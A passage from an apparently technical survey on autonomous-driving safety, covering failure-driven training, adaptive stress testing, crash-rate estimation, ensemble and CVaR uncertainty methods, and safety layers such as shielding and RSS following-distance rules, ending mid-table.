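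The table shows how often each method crashed or left the road in the hardest 1 per cent of test segments. BC is plain imitation, MGAIL is imitation trained in a simulator, and SAC is reinforcement learning alone. The last column gives the distance that the policies trained on hard segments covered in the full test set, as a share of the human driver's distance.

| Method | Failures, trained on all segments | Failures, trained on the hardest 10% | Distance covered |
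|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.7% | 5.8% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 7.3% | 4.2% | 97% |
| SAC | 5.3% | 4.3% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 3.7% | 2.6% | 88% |

Training on harder segments helped every method, and adding RL to imitation helped further. But selecting too narrowly made results worse. When Lu and colleagues trained BC-SAC only on the hardest 1 per cent of segments, its failure rate rose from 2.6 to 3.6 per cent. The gain on hard segments also came with worse performance in ordinary driving. On the full test set, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL, in 2.8 against 2.5 per cent of segments, and covered less distance.

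The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle did. In 15 of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures, a replayed vehicle hit the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle was no longer where the human driver had been. This happened in only 6 of 40 failures for MGAIL, which stayed closer to the human's path. BC-SAC may therefore be safer than its failure rate suggests.

These hard cases are also much more common than the swerve in the first example. A ten-second segment from the hardest 1 per cent comes up about once every 17 minutes of driving.

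### Turning failures into new practice

A recording of a dangerous moment gives a policy one situation to practise. *World Engine* (2026) describes a way to turn it into many:

1. A camera-based policy learns by imitation from recorded driving.
2. The policy plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether that path hits anything or leaves the road.
3. For each failure, software reconstructs the scene in 3D from the camera and lidar recordings, so that the simulator can draw what the cameras would see from a new position.
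4. A generative model trained on traffic creates different behaviour for the other vehicles, such as a sudden cut-in. One scene can yield hundreds of variants.
5. The policy trains with RL on a mixture of these scenes and ordinary recordings. A penalty for moving away from the original policy keeps it from forgetting how to drive normally.

In the public version of the experiment, the policy first learned from about 50,000 nuPlan scenes and failed in 5,340 of them. The additional training took 11 hours, after 179 hours of initial training. The test used failure-prone scenes from a separate set of recordings. A run was a success if the car went four seconds without a collision or leaving the road:

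| Additional training | Success | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of failure scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Generated variants, replayed | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| The policy's own driving in failure scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

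Adding ordinary data made the policy crash more often in these scenes, and adding recordings of the failure scenes hardly changed its success rate. Adding replayed variants raised the success rate sharply but reduced progress by almost a third. Part of the gain in success may come from excessive caution, because a car can get through four seconds safely by braking hard. The full method raised the success rate without reducing progress.

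Any new policy can look better than it is on a test set of failure-prone scenes, because the original policy probably does badly there partly by chance. But this effect should also have helped the policies trained on ordinary recordings or on recordings of failure scenes, and neither had a higher success rate than the original.

The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which had learned from 80,000 hours of recordings. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5 per cent in 643 rare cut-in scenarios, by 15.8 per cent with pedestrians and cyclists in other rare scenarios, and by 13.2 per cent with moving road users in ordinary ones. On public roads in Shanghai, the improved policy drove 200 kilometres without an intervention, while the original needed one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a policy that averages one intervention per 200 kilometres would still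 complete such a test without any 37 per cent of the time.

Other methods differ mainly in what they do with a failure. *RefineDrive* (2026) corrects the path that led to a crash and trains the policy on the correction before using RL. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) uses failed paths that were close to a human driver's as examples to avoid. In *From Failures to Fixes* (2025), a language model reads records of collisions and traffic violations and recommends scenarios for further training.

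*World Engine* acknowledges that searching recordings for failures cannot uncover a type of danger that nobody has recorded. Even recorded dangers usually end well, because the human driver brakes in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that models trained on such recordings therefore tend to predict a safe outcome after a dangerous action, even when that outcome does not follow from the movements in the scene. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues likewise found that models trained only on expert driving represent hazardous behaviour poorly.

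This affects tree search as well as training. If a planner used such a model to simulate traffic, even a reckless action might appear to end safely in every rollout. Importance sampling would not help, because it cannot reweight a crash that the model never generates. *SAFER* (2026) addresses the gap by using failures that drivers stage. An expert marks what the driver should have done in the moments before each failure, and the planner learns to predict risk from these examples.

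### Using search and learning to cause crashes

MCTS and deep RL can also search for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, the algorithm controls the car's surroundings instead of the car, and its reward is highest when the car crashes in a plausible way. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used a modified tree search to find likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype warning system. The method can also compare two versions of a system by searching for situations where only one fails.

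Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every step, the algorithm chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The reward for each step was

−log(1 + M)

where M measures how far these choices are from normal, in standard deviations. A pedestrian who keeps walking steadily while the sensors work perfectly costs nothing, and a step with M = 3 costs 1.4. If the simulation ended without a crash, the algorithm lost another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore first learned to cause a crash, then to cause one with the least unusual behaviour.

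The car followed a version of IDM that ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. MCTS, with 2,000 iterations, and deep RL both exploited this weakness. Deep RL used fewer simulation steps and found crashes that were more likely to occur. One reason is that MCTS chose among random seeds, so its crash sequences included small, unnecessary disturbances that added up over 100 steps. Deep RL could learn to leave them out.

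The most likely crash is not always informative. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that adaptive stress testing often produced crashes no driver could have avoided and kept rediscovering the same kinds. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward uncovered a wider range of failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) instead dropped the hand-written hints and used Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising intermediate situations and explores from there. Go-Explore found failures in longer scenarios where MCTS and deep RL found none.

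Stress testing finds examples of failure but does not estimate how often the car would crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) estimates the crash rate by combining failure search with importance sampling. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally behave like recorded drivers. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and each resulting crash receives a weight based on how likely that behaviour is in real traffic.

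Training this network suffered from the same shortage of informative data. In a first experiment, PPO controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed. Ordinary PPO made no progress. Feng and colleagues then discarded every step at which a crash within about a second was impossible, and treated the remaining steps as consecutive. This removed 99.3 per cent of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. This filter does not depend on a critic that can already identify danger, because it selects steps where a crash is physically possible. Gigaflow's filter instead selects steps where the outcome differed greatly from the critic's prediction.

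To measure a crash rate, the network needs a different reward. It receives a penalty for crashes with large weights, because a few of these could swing the whole estimate. The main experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway:

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 310 |
| Tests needed to estimate the rate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

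On average, each crash in the trained traffic counted as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The weighted crash rate and the mix of crash types matched those in natural traffic, and the method needed about 2,100 times fewer tests, or about 2,400 times fewer at a simulated roundabout. The estimate still depends on the model of natural traffic, which determines the weights. If that model makes dangerous cut-ins too rare, the rates from trained and natural traffic will both underestimate the crash rate on real roads.

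### Who caused Gigaflow's collisions?

A count of crashes in a benchmark also depends on the simulated traffic. Gigaflow's policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched each collision, published the videos, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Bad starting position or sensor error | 9 | 78 |
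| Behaviour of other simulated road users | 6 | 104 |
| Gigaflow at fault and able to avoid it | 0 | 5 |

The collisions in the first row provide almost no evidence about the policy, because another road user typically overlapped with the car at the start or suddenly appeared inside its outline. Replaying the recorded human drivers' paths among Waymax's simulated traffic led to collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.42 per cent for Gigaflow, which gives some support for blaming Waymax. A policy trained by plain imitation collided in 4.6 per cent, so a good driver can avoid most collisions in this benchmark.

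The second row is harder to judge. In nuPlan, four collisions involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to get out of the way, and two involved vehicles that ran a red light. In Waymax, other vehicles did things such as swerving straight into the car. Even if these road users were at fault, the collisions may have been avoidable. A careful human driver who notices a car approaching a red light too fast will sometimes wait. The Gigaflow driver was also trained to stay safe without other people's cooperation.

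The published audit shows only that the policy had an avoidable collision in between 1 in about 8,800 and 1 in about 400 Waymax scenarios, depending on how many of the collisions in the second row were avoidable. Tree search could narrow this range by starting a few seconds before each collision, with the other vehicles' movements known, and looking for any sequence of actions that avoids the crash. On nuPlan, completing all 1,118 scenarios without an avoidable collision would be weak evidence about rare dangers, because a policy that has one in every 370 scenarios on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

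In CARLA, a fifth of Gigaflow's recorded infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a policy could avoid these only by overfitting to that type of scenario. Memorising where the scripted pedestrians appear would be overfitting, but slowing down near people at the kerb would also help on real streets.

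### 17.5 years among copies of itself

Gigaflow's average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, among copies of itself, corresponds to 17.5 years of driving. An incident was a collision or a departure from the road. The test conditions were much easier than those in training:

- The penalties for collisions and for leaving the road had the highest values used in training.
- Each world contained 50 vehicles, compared with up to 150 in training, and none was as small as a pedestrian or as long as a large lorry.
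- The vehicles moved without random disturbances, and the traffic lights followed CARLA's normal pattern.
- The policy chose an action 15 times per second instead of about 3 times, and observed up to 40 other vehicles instead of 20.
- Each vehicle treated itself as 10 centimetres larger on every side than it was.

These settings are sensible for simulating traffic that rarely crashes, which was one purpose of the test, but they reveal little about how the policy would do among people. The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each and 98 hours in total, so even counting only the five collisions that the researchers blamed on Gigaflow, there was one every 20 hours. Those scenarios begin in the middle of traffic, often in busy places, and perception errors or odd behaviour by other vehicles contributed to the five collisions. Still, the two rates differ by a factor of almost 8,000, which shows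 how much the collision rate depends on the surroundings.

The test also cannot reveal driving habits that work only when the other vehicles run copies of the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that policies built on Gigaflow's ideas depended too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, a weakness that would not cause a crash in a test where every vehicle cooperates.

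When incidents are this rare, errors in the simulator matter too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare software bugs caused most of the remaining collisions during development. The team repeatedly had to find and fix these bugs before it could measure the policy's own mistakes.

### Dangers that nobody modelled

A simulated crash rate covers only the dangers in the simulator. Suppose that a policy crashes once every 3 million kilometres in simulation, but that dangers the simulator leaves out, such as black ice or a load falling from a lorry, cause a crash every 100,000 kilometres on real roads. With both kinds of danger, the policy would crash about once every 97,000 kilometres. If further training made it ten times safer in the simulator, that figure would improve only to about 99,700 kilometres.

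The methods for finding failures have the same limit, because more search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. The stress test at the crossing could change the pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors, but not add a second car or make the road slippery. The trained traffic in Feng and colleagues' simulator performs known manoeuvres more often but does not produce new ones.

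Broad training can still prepare a policy for some things its designers did not model. Gigaflow's simulator does not explicitly hide road users behind obstacles, yet the policy drove well on benchmarks whose recorded data contained blocked views, wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. Varied practice probably taught it to leave a margin for surprises. That margin helps with an unfamiliar danger if the right response is one the policy has practised, such as braking or moving aside. It may help less on black ice, where the brakes and steering would not work as they did in the simulator.

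## Can the car tell when its own choice is uncertain or too risky?

A trained policy outputs an action whether the road is dry or covered in black ice. If the software could detect that a situation was unlike anything in training, the car could slow down or switch to a simpler, more cautious driving rule in time. Familiar situations can also be dangerous. Even after a policy has trained on blind crossings for years of simulated driving, a hidden car can still emerge at the wrong moment.

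### Measuring disagreement between networks

A common way to detect a lack of experience (epistemic uncertainty) is to train several Q-networks, called an ensemble. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random half of the simulated experience. The networks learn similar estimates of the return for situations that occur often in training, but their estimates can differ in unfamiliar situations because the training data doesn't constrain them there.

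They may agree anyway, because similar networks tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Randomised prior functions make this less likely. The estimate of network *k* is then a sum of two parts:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Training changes only f_k. The prior p_k keeps its random starting weights, and β scales its output. Suppose the true return from keeping the lane is 8, and the scaled priors of two networks output 3 and −2. With enough training, the trainable parts learn to output 5 and 10, so both sums are 8. Then the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane, which never happened in training, and the scaled priors output 6 and −4. If the trainable parts, which have not learned to compensate, still output 5 and 10, the sums are 11 and 6, and the gap shows that the situation is new.

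*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) measures disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. If four networks estimate 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1, the coefficient is 0.007. If they estimate 8, 9, 11 and 12, it is 0.16, although the mean is 10 in both cases. The car takes the action with the highest mean among those whose coefficient is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it takes a fixed fallback action.

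Dividing by the mean can push an action with a mean return close to zero over the threshold even if the networks almost agree. A threshold on the variance avoids this, but it has to be set to fit the scale of the rewards.

### Tests in unfamiliar traffic

In the highway study, ten networks learned to drive a 16-metre truck on a one-way motorway among cars whose drivers wanted to travel at 15 to 35 m/s. After about four million training steps, the coefficient for the chosen action settled around 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The fallback was to stay in the lane and brake at 4 m/s².

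They then placed the truck in situations it had never met in training. In one, it was travelling at 25 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic in the next lane prevented a lane change. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave its highest mean estimate to keeping the speed, which would have caused a crash. However, the coefficient exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, so the truck braked hard. It needed only 78 metres to stop.

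In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck would use for overtaking. The DQN agent changed lane and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave the lane change the highest estimate, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook once the car had passed.

With oncoming traffic, the coefficient was above 0.2, ten times the threshold. Detecting the danger is not enough here, because braking does not move the truck out of an oncoming vehicle's path. The study demonstrates the method in individual situations and does not estimate how often it would prevent a crash.

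In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a car to choose four times per second whether to go, give way or follow one of the crossing vehicles. The coefficient was below 0.15 in 99 per cent of decisions in familiar traffic, and they set the threshold at 0.2. Above that, the car gave way, with harder braking than normal. In 100 test drives like those in training, the threshold removed the few remaining collisions, probably because these arose in situations that were rare in training. As in the motorway exit task, 100 drives are too few to rule out a low failure rate.

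In training, the crossing vehicles had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. When they travelled at up to 20 m/s, the threshold prevented most collisions, and the car used the fallback in more drives. Some of these uses were probably unnecessary. At four decisions per second, even one false alarm in 1,000 decisions would make the car brake about every four minutes.

### Choosing by the worst outcomes

An action can be risky even when the networks agree about it. Suppose action A returns +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 otherwise, while action B always returns 0.3. The mean return of A is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so a policy that maximises the mean chooses A, even if every network in the ensemble predicts these returns and probabilities exactly.

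Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes only. The parameter α sets what share of the outcomes counts. With α = 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of A's outcomes consist of the 1 per cent that bring −50 and another 4 per cent that bring +1:

CVaR = (0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −9.2

B's CVaR is 0.3, so a policy that maximises CVaR chooses B. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the policy chooses A. The choice switches from B to A as α rises past 0.73.

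To calculate CVaR, the network has to learn the distribution of returns instead of only its mean. In one method, the network receives an extra input τ between 0 and 1 and outputs a quantile, the return that the drive will fall below with probability τ. For action A, the correct output is −50 for any τ below 0.01 and +1 for any τ above it. The training target has the same form as in DQN, but the loss weights returns above and below the estimate differently. For τ = 0.05, a return below the estimate lowers it with a weight of 0.95, and a return above the estimate raises it with a weight of 0.05. These effects balance when 5 per cent of returns lie below the estimate. The car can compute CVaR by averaging the outputs for values of τ between 0 and α.

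CVaR cannot account for a danger that is missing from the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which a car can take a safe detour or a short cut across three hazardous squares. Each square carries a 10 per cent risk of a crash, so about 27 per cent of drives along the short cut end in one. If the data contain only two visits to each square, there is a 53 per cent chance that they include no crashes, in which case CVaR computed from those data would show no risk. In the experiment, a planner that maximised CVaR under a single estimated model was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazards. A planner that considered a range of crash probabilities consistent with the data took the safe route throughout.

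### Ensemble Quantile Networks

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) combines the two estimates. Each of ten networks learns quantiles and has its own random prior. To measure risk, the method averages each quantile over the networks and calculates the variance across quantiles. To measure lack of experience, it averages each network's quantiles and calculates the variance across networks. If either variance exceeds its limit, the car stops before the intersection. If it is too late to stop there, the car carries out the policy's choice, because stopping in the middle of the intersection would cause more collisions.

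In the tests, a 12-metre truck had to cross a road with blocked views. The crossing cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more common than if their drivers had braked. With sparse traffic, a quantile network trained to maximise the mean return drove through at full speed unless it saw a car. It collided in 10.8 per cent of drives and took 15.8 seconds on average. With α = 0.5, the truck slowed down until it could see the crossing road. Collisions fell to 0.1 per cent, and the average time rose to 24.0 seconds.

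The policy that maximised the mean chose the fast approach because the rewards favoured it, not because it had failed to learn. A crossing earned 10 points and a collision lost 10, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. Discounted to the start, a crossing after 15.8 seconds is worth about 4.4 points, and one after 24 seconds only 2.9. Even with an 11 per cent risk of collision, the fast approach is worth about 3.5. A collision penalty of more than about 22 would have made the slow approach better, so CVaR partly made up for a mild penalty. Hoel and colleagues warn that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training, which limits how far developers can rely on larger penalties instead.

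In dense traffic, more caution meant fewer collisions and longer waits. The limits in the table are standard deviations of the return:

| Method | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantiles, mean return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Quantiles, CVaR with α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Quantiles, CVaR with α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Quantiles, risk limit 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
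| Quantiles, risk limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble, risk limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, risk limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble, risk limit 1.5 and disagreement limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The last few collisions were the hardest to remove without long delays. With the ensemble, a stricter risk limit eliminated them but made the average crossing 24 seconds longer. A limit on disagreement among the networks also eliminated them but added less than 2 seconds, because it stopped the truck only in the rare situations that the networks had learned poorly. This is the study's strongest evidence for estimating both kinds of uncertainty.

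A developer can change the limits after training, but each value of α requires a new training run because a return depends on what the car does later. Suppose that approaching a blind crossing is safe if the car then slows down, and dangerous if it keeps its speed. A network trained to maximise the mean predicts returns for a car that keeps its speed. If a developer switches to CVaR without retraining, the approach looks dangerous, and the car may avoid it even though slowing down afterwards would make it safe.

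Limits on variance have a different weakness. Variance measures spread in both directions, so a small chance of an unusually high return can also trigger the fallback. These limits also need a safe fallback, which is easier to find before a junction than on a motorway.

Hoel and colleagues tested the truck in unfamiliar traffic by raising the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions increased sharply. With a strict enough limit, the truck rarely collided but more often failed to cross within 100 seconds.

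### Limiting risk during tree search

MCTS can also take account of the worst outcomes, because it already simulates many of them. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, give each step a cost as well as a reward and set a budget for the CVaR of the total cost. At each node, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + exploration bonus − λ · (estimated CVaR + cost bonus − remaining budget)

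The factor λ sets how heavily the search penalizes risk. It rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget and falls when it does not. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the search treats rarely visited situations as riskier.

The guarantee for the first version assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that the search visits every node inside the tree often enough. By the formula, each node needs about 148,000 visits to keep the error for the worst 10 per cent of outcomes within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. Even if the error can be as large as 1, a quarter of the budget in the driving tests, each node needs about 1,500 visits. A search with 2,000 simulations could reach that number only near the root.

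The guarantee for W-MCTS assumes that real traffic differs from the model by no more than the margin allows. This assumption makes sense if each visit adds new data about the real world. But in a planner with a fixed traffic model, extra simulations shrink the margin without correcting the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in a grid with hazardous squares and in four scenarios of Highway-env, a simple two-dimensional driving simulator in which the other vehicles follow IDM. These are averages over 30 runs:

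| Planner | Highway: reward | Highway: CVaR of cost | Intersection: reward | Intersection: CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| W-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The mean reward and mean cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for all seven methods in all four scenarios, so when the cost falls, the reward rises by almost the same amount. The reward therefore cannot show how much progress the car gave up for safety. The cost also combines crashes with lesser faults, such as drifting out of the lane, so the table does not give crash rates.

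### Networks that agree and are wrong

All networks in an ensemble learn from the same simulator. If the simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, even ten networks will all learn to rate cutting in as safe. On a real road, the positions and speeds before the merge may look just like those in training, so the networks' estimates will differ little until the other driver fails to brake. The studies from 2020 and 2021 do not cover this case, because their unfamiliar situations all differed from training in something the networks received as input, such as another vehicle's speed or direction. Even in those situations, the 2021 method worked poorly with too few networks or too small a value of β.

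Newer evidence is fairly encouraging for familiar surroundings. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used a single network to estimate a self-play policy's uncertainty. They ran it five times on each input, each time with a random fifth of the units in one layer switched off, and measured how much the outputs varied. They sorted 113,000 simulated drives on 10,000 Waymo maps new to the policy by uncertainty. In the most certain tenth, 1.0 per cent of drives ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal, compared with 15.0 per cent in the least certain tenth.

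This signal would still be a poor trigger for an emergency fallback. If the car switched to a fallback in the least certain tenth of drives, the switch would be needless in 85 per cent of them and, judging by the policy's overall failure rates, would miss roughly half of all failures. Marvi and colleagues also converted uncertainty into predicted failure probabilities, which differed from the observed rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. A model that predicted the average failure rate for every drive would also do well on this measure, so the fifteenfold difference between the two groups is better evidence that uncertainty predicts failure. The maps were new to the policy but came from the same collection as its training maps, so the result is only weak evidence of how the signal would perform in unfamiliar kinds of traffic.

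Uncertainty may be more useful during training, as the earlier studies suggested. Marvi and colleagues rewarded half of the simulated drivers for making their neighbours' networks less certain, so that the other half practised in difficult situations. They then tested the trained policy on nuPlan scenes, which it had never trained on. By their scoring, it reached its goal without a collision in 99.1 per cent of drives, compared with 98.0 per cent for a policy trained by ordinary self-play.

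A learned distribution of returns can also be wrong. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked such distributions in three simplified Atari games. Prasad took the situations where a network predicted the largest difference in risk between its two best actions, restarted the game from each one 2,000 times per action, and recorded the real returns. The returns contradicted 40 to 95 per cent of these predictions, depending on the game and the algorithm. In some Breakout positions, the network predicted different risks for the two actions even though the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return.

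Training with CVaR did not solve the problem. Averaging five networks reduced the share of false predictions from 95 to 81 per cent in one game, from 100 to 98 per cent in another and from 95 to 57 per cent in the third. The quality of decisions based on these predictions varied just as much between games. In Breakout, choosing by CVaR led to the safer action in 81 per cent of the cases tested, compared with 44 per cent when choosing by mean return. In Seaquest it did so in only 34 per cent, compared with 63 per cent.

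The networks did much better in a game that Prasad built around gambles of known, visible size, where the check confirmed 96 to 100 per cent of the real differences in risk. A blind crossing resembles this game because one action is clearly much riskier than another. This probably explains why CVaR reduced collisions so much at the crossing. Small differences in risk between two ordinary lane positions may be closer to the Atari cases. Developers could run the same check in a driving simulator, which can also restart from any moment.

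### Caution that stops the car

A fixed threshold can leave the car stuck. If the car stops because the traffic is unfamiliar, waiting does not make the traffic familiar, so the fallback may keep it stopped. Fixed levels of risk aversion cause a similar problem, and *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that they can make a robot too conservative in dense, fast-changing traffic.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, measured how often this happens at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Their system, RUDC, trains five quantile networks with random priors to maximise the mean of the worst 25 per cent of returns. It calculates uncertainty by adding the networks' disagreement about these worst returns to the spread within each network's worst returns. This sum sets how strict a separate safety filter is. The filter loosens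 while uncertainty is below the 95th percentile of its usual range, tightens above that, and tightens twice as fast beyond the 97.5th percentile. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also measures disagreement between networks about the worst returns.

The table shows results for left turns across dense traffic. A drive counts as frozen if the car runs out of time because it is making too little progress:

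| Method | Completed the turn | Froze | Crash or traffic violation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (SAC) | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Recovery RL, fixed threshold | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% | 5.4 m/s |
| RUDC | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy at a fixed threshold, froze in almost half of the drives and still had twice as many crashes and violations as RUDC. In lighter traffic, it froze in 42.0 per cent of drives, compared with 3.2 per cent for RUDC. Strong caution therefore does not guarantee safety, and a car can avoid most freezing without becoming less safe. But the two systems differ in more than their thresholds, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from adjusting the filter.

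Tying the strength of the safety filter to confidence also makes errors shared by all the networks more dangerous. In the 2020 and 2021 systems, low disagreement only leaves the policy in control, but in RUDC, low uncertainty also loosens the safety filter. If all five networks wrongly predict that another driver will yield, the filter restricts the car less when it should be strict.

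## Can a separate safety check rule out dangerous actions?

Unlike RUDC's filter, a safety layer can check actions against rules that do not depend on the networks' confidence. If the policy selects a move into the left lane, for example, the layer calculates whether the car behind in that lane could still brake in time. If that car could not, the layer blocks the move, even if the networks predict a high return.

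### Masking, correcting and taking over

With action masking, the safety check removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. For example, a policy might assign probabilities of 0.5 to moving left, 0.3 to keeping the lane and 0.2 to braking. If moving left fails the check, the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The 2019 highway study by Hoel and colleagues used this kind of mask to block dangerous lane changes.

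A safety layer can also correct the action after the policy has chosen it. If the policy chooses an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² but the check allows at most −0.5 m/s², the car brakes at 0.5 m/s², the closest value that passes. A lane change has no obvious closest alternative, so when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the layer can instead take the policy's next-best action that passes.

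A cruder method replaces the unsafe action with a fixed emergency manoeuvre, like the fallbacks the ensembles used when their networks disagreed. This takes little computation because the layer needs only one safe action, whereas a mask has to check every action on the list. However, even a small violation of a limit can then cause a full emergency stop.

### What the policy learns from the check

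When a policy trains with a mask, it never carries out a blocked action, so it explores fewer options and often learns faster. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With masks that blocked actions whose risk exceeded 1 or 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Without a mask, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

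When the safety layer corrects an action, the learning algorithm must credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the policy proposes cutting in, the layer makes the car keep its lane, and the car receives a reward of 0.9. If the algorithm credits cutting in with the 0.9, the policy learns to propose it again, although the car never did it. If it credits keeping the lane, the policy learns nothing about cutting in. If it credits cutting in but subtracts a penalty of 1, the policy learns to avoid proposing it.

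*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on a simulated pendulum and drone. On the drone task, the penalty led to the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the critic learn from the action the agent carried out. That suits algorithms like DQN, which can learn from any action. PPO is designed for data from the current policy, and Krasowski and colleagues found that crediting the reward to the replacement action clearly harmed its training. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may differ for driving.

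A policy can come to rely on the check. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note that if an unsafe proposal earns the reward of its safe replacement, the best policy may still propose unsafe actions. Penalizing these proposals does not guarantee that the policy will stop making them, so they conclude that the check has to stay active after training. A masked policy has a similar problem, because it never experiences the consequences of the blocked actions during training.

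The policy is therefore a poor backup for the safety check. If a sensor error makes a dangerous lane change look safe, the check allows it, and the policy may not have learned to avoid it.

### The safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a check are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

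For the first rule, they calculate the smallest gap that lets a car stop behind a leader that brakes hard without warning:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate before responding. After that it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. Take two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² by the follower and 8 m/s² by the leader:

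| Part of the formula | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | follower's travel at its current speed before it responds | 12.5 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | extra travel if it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
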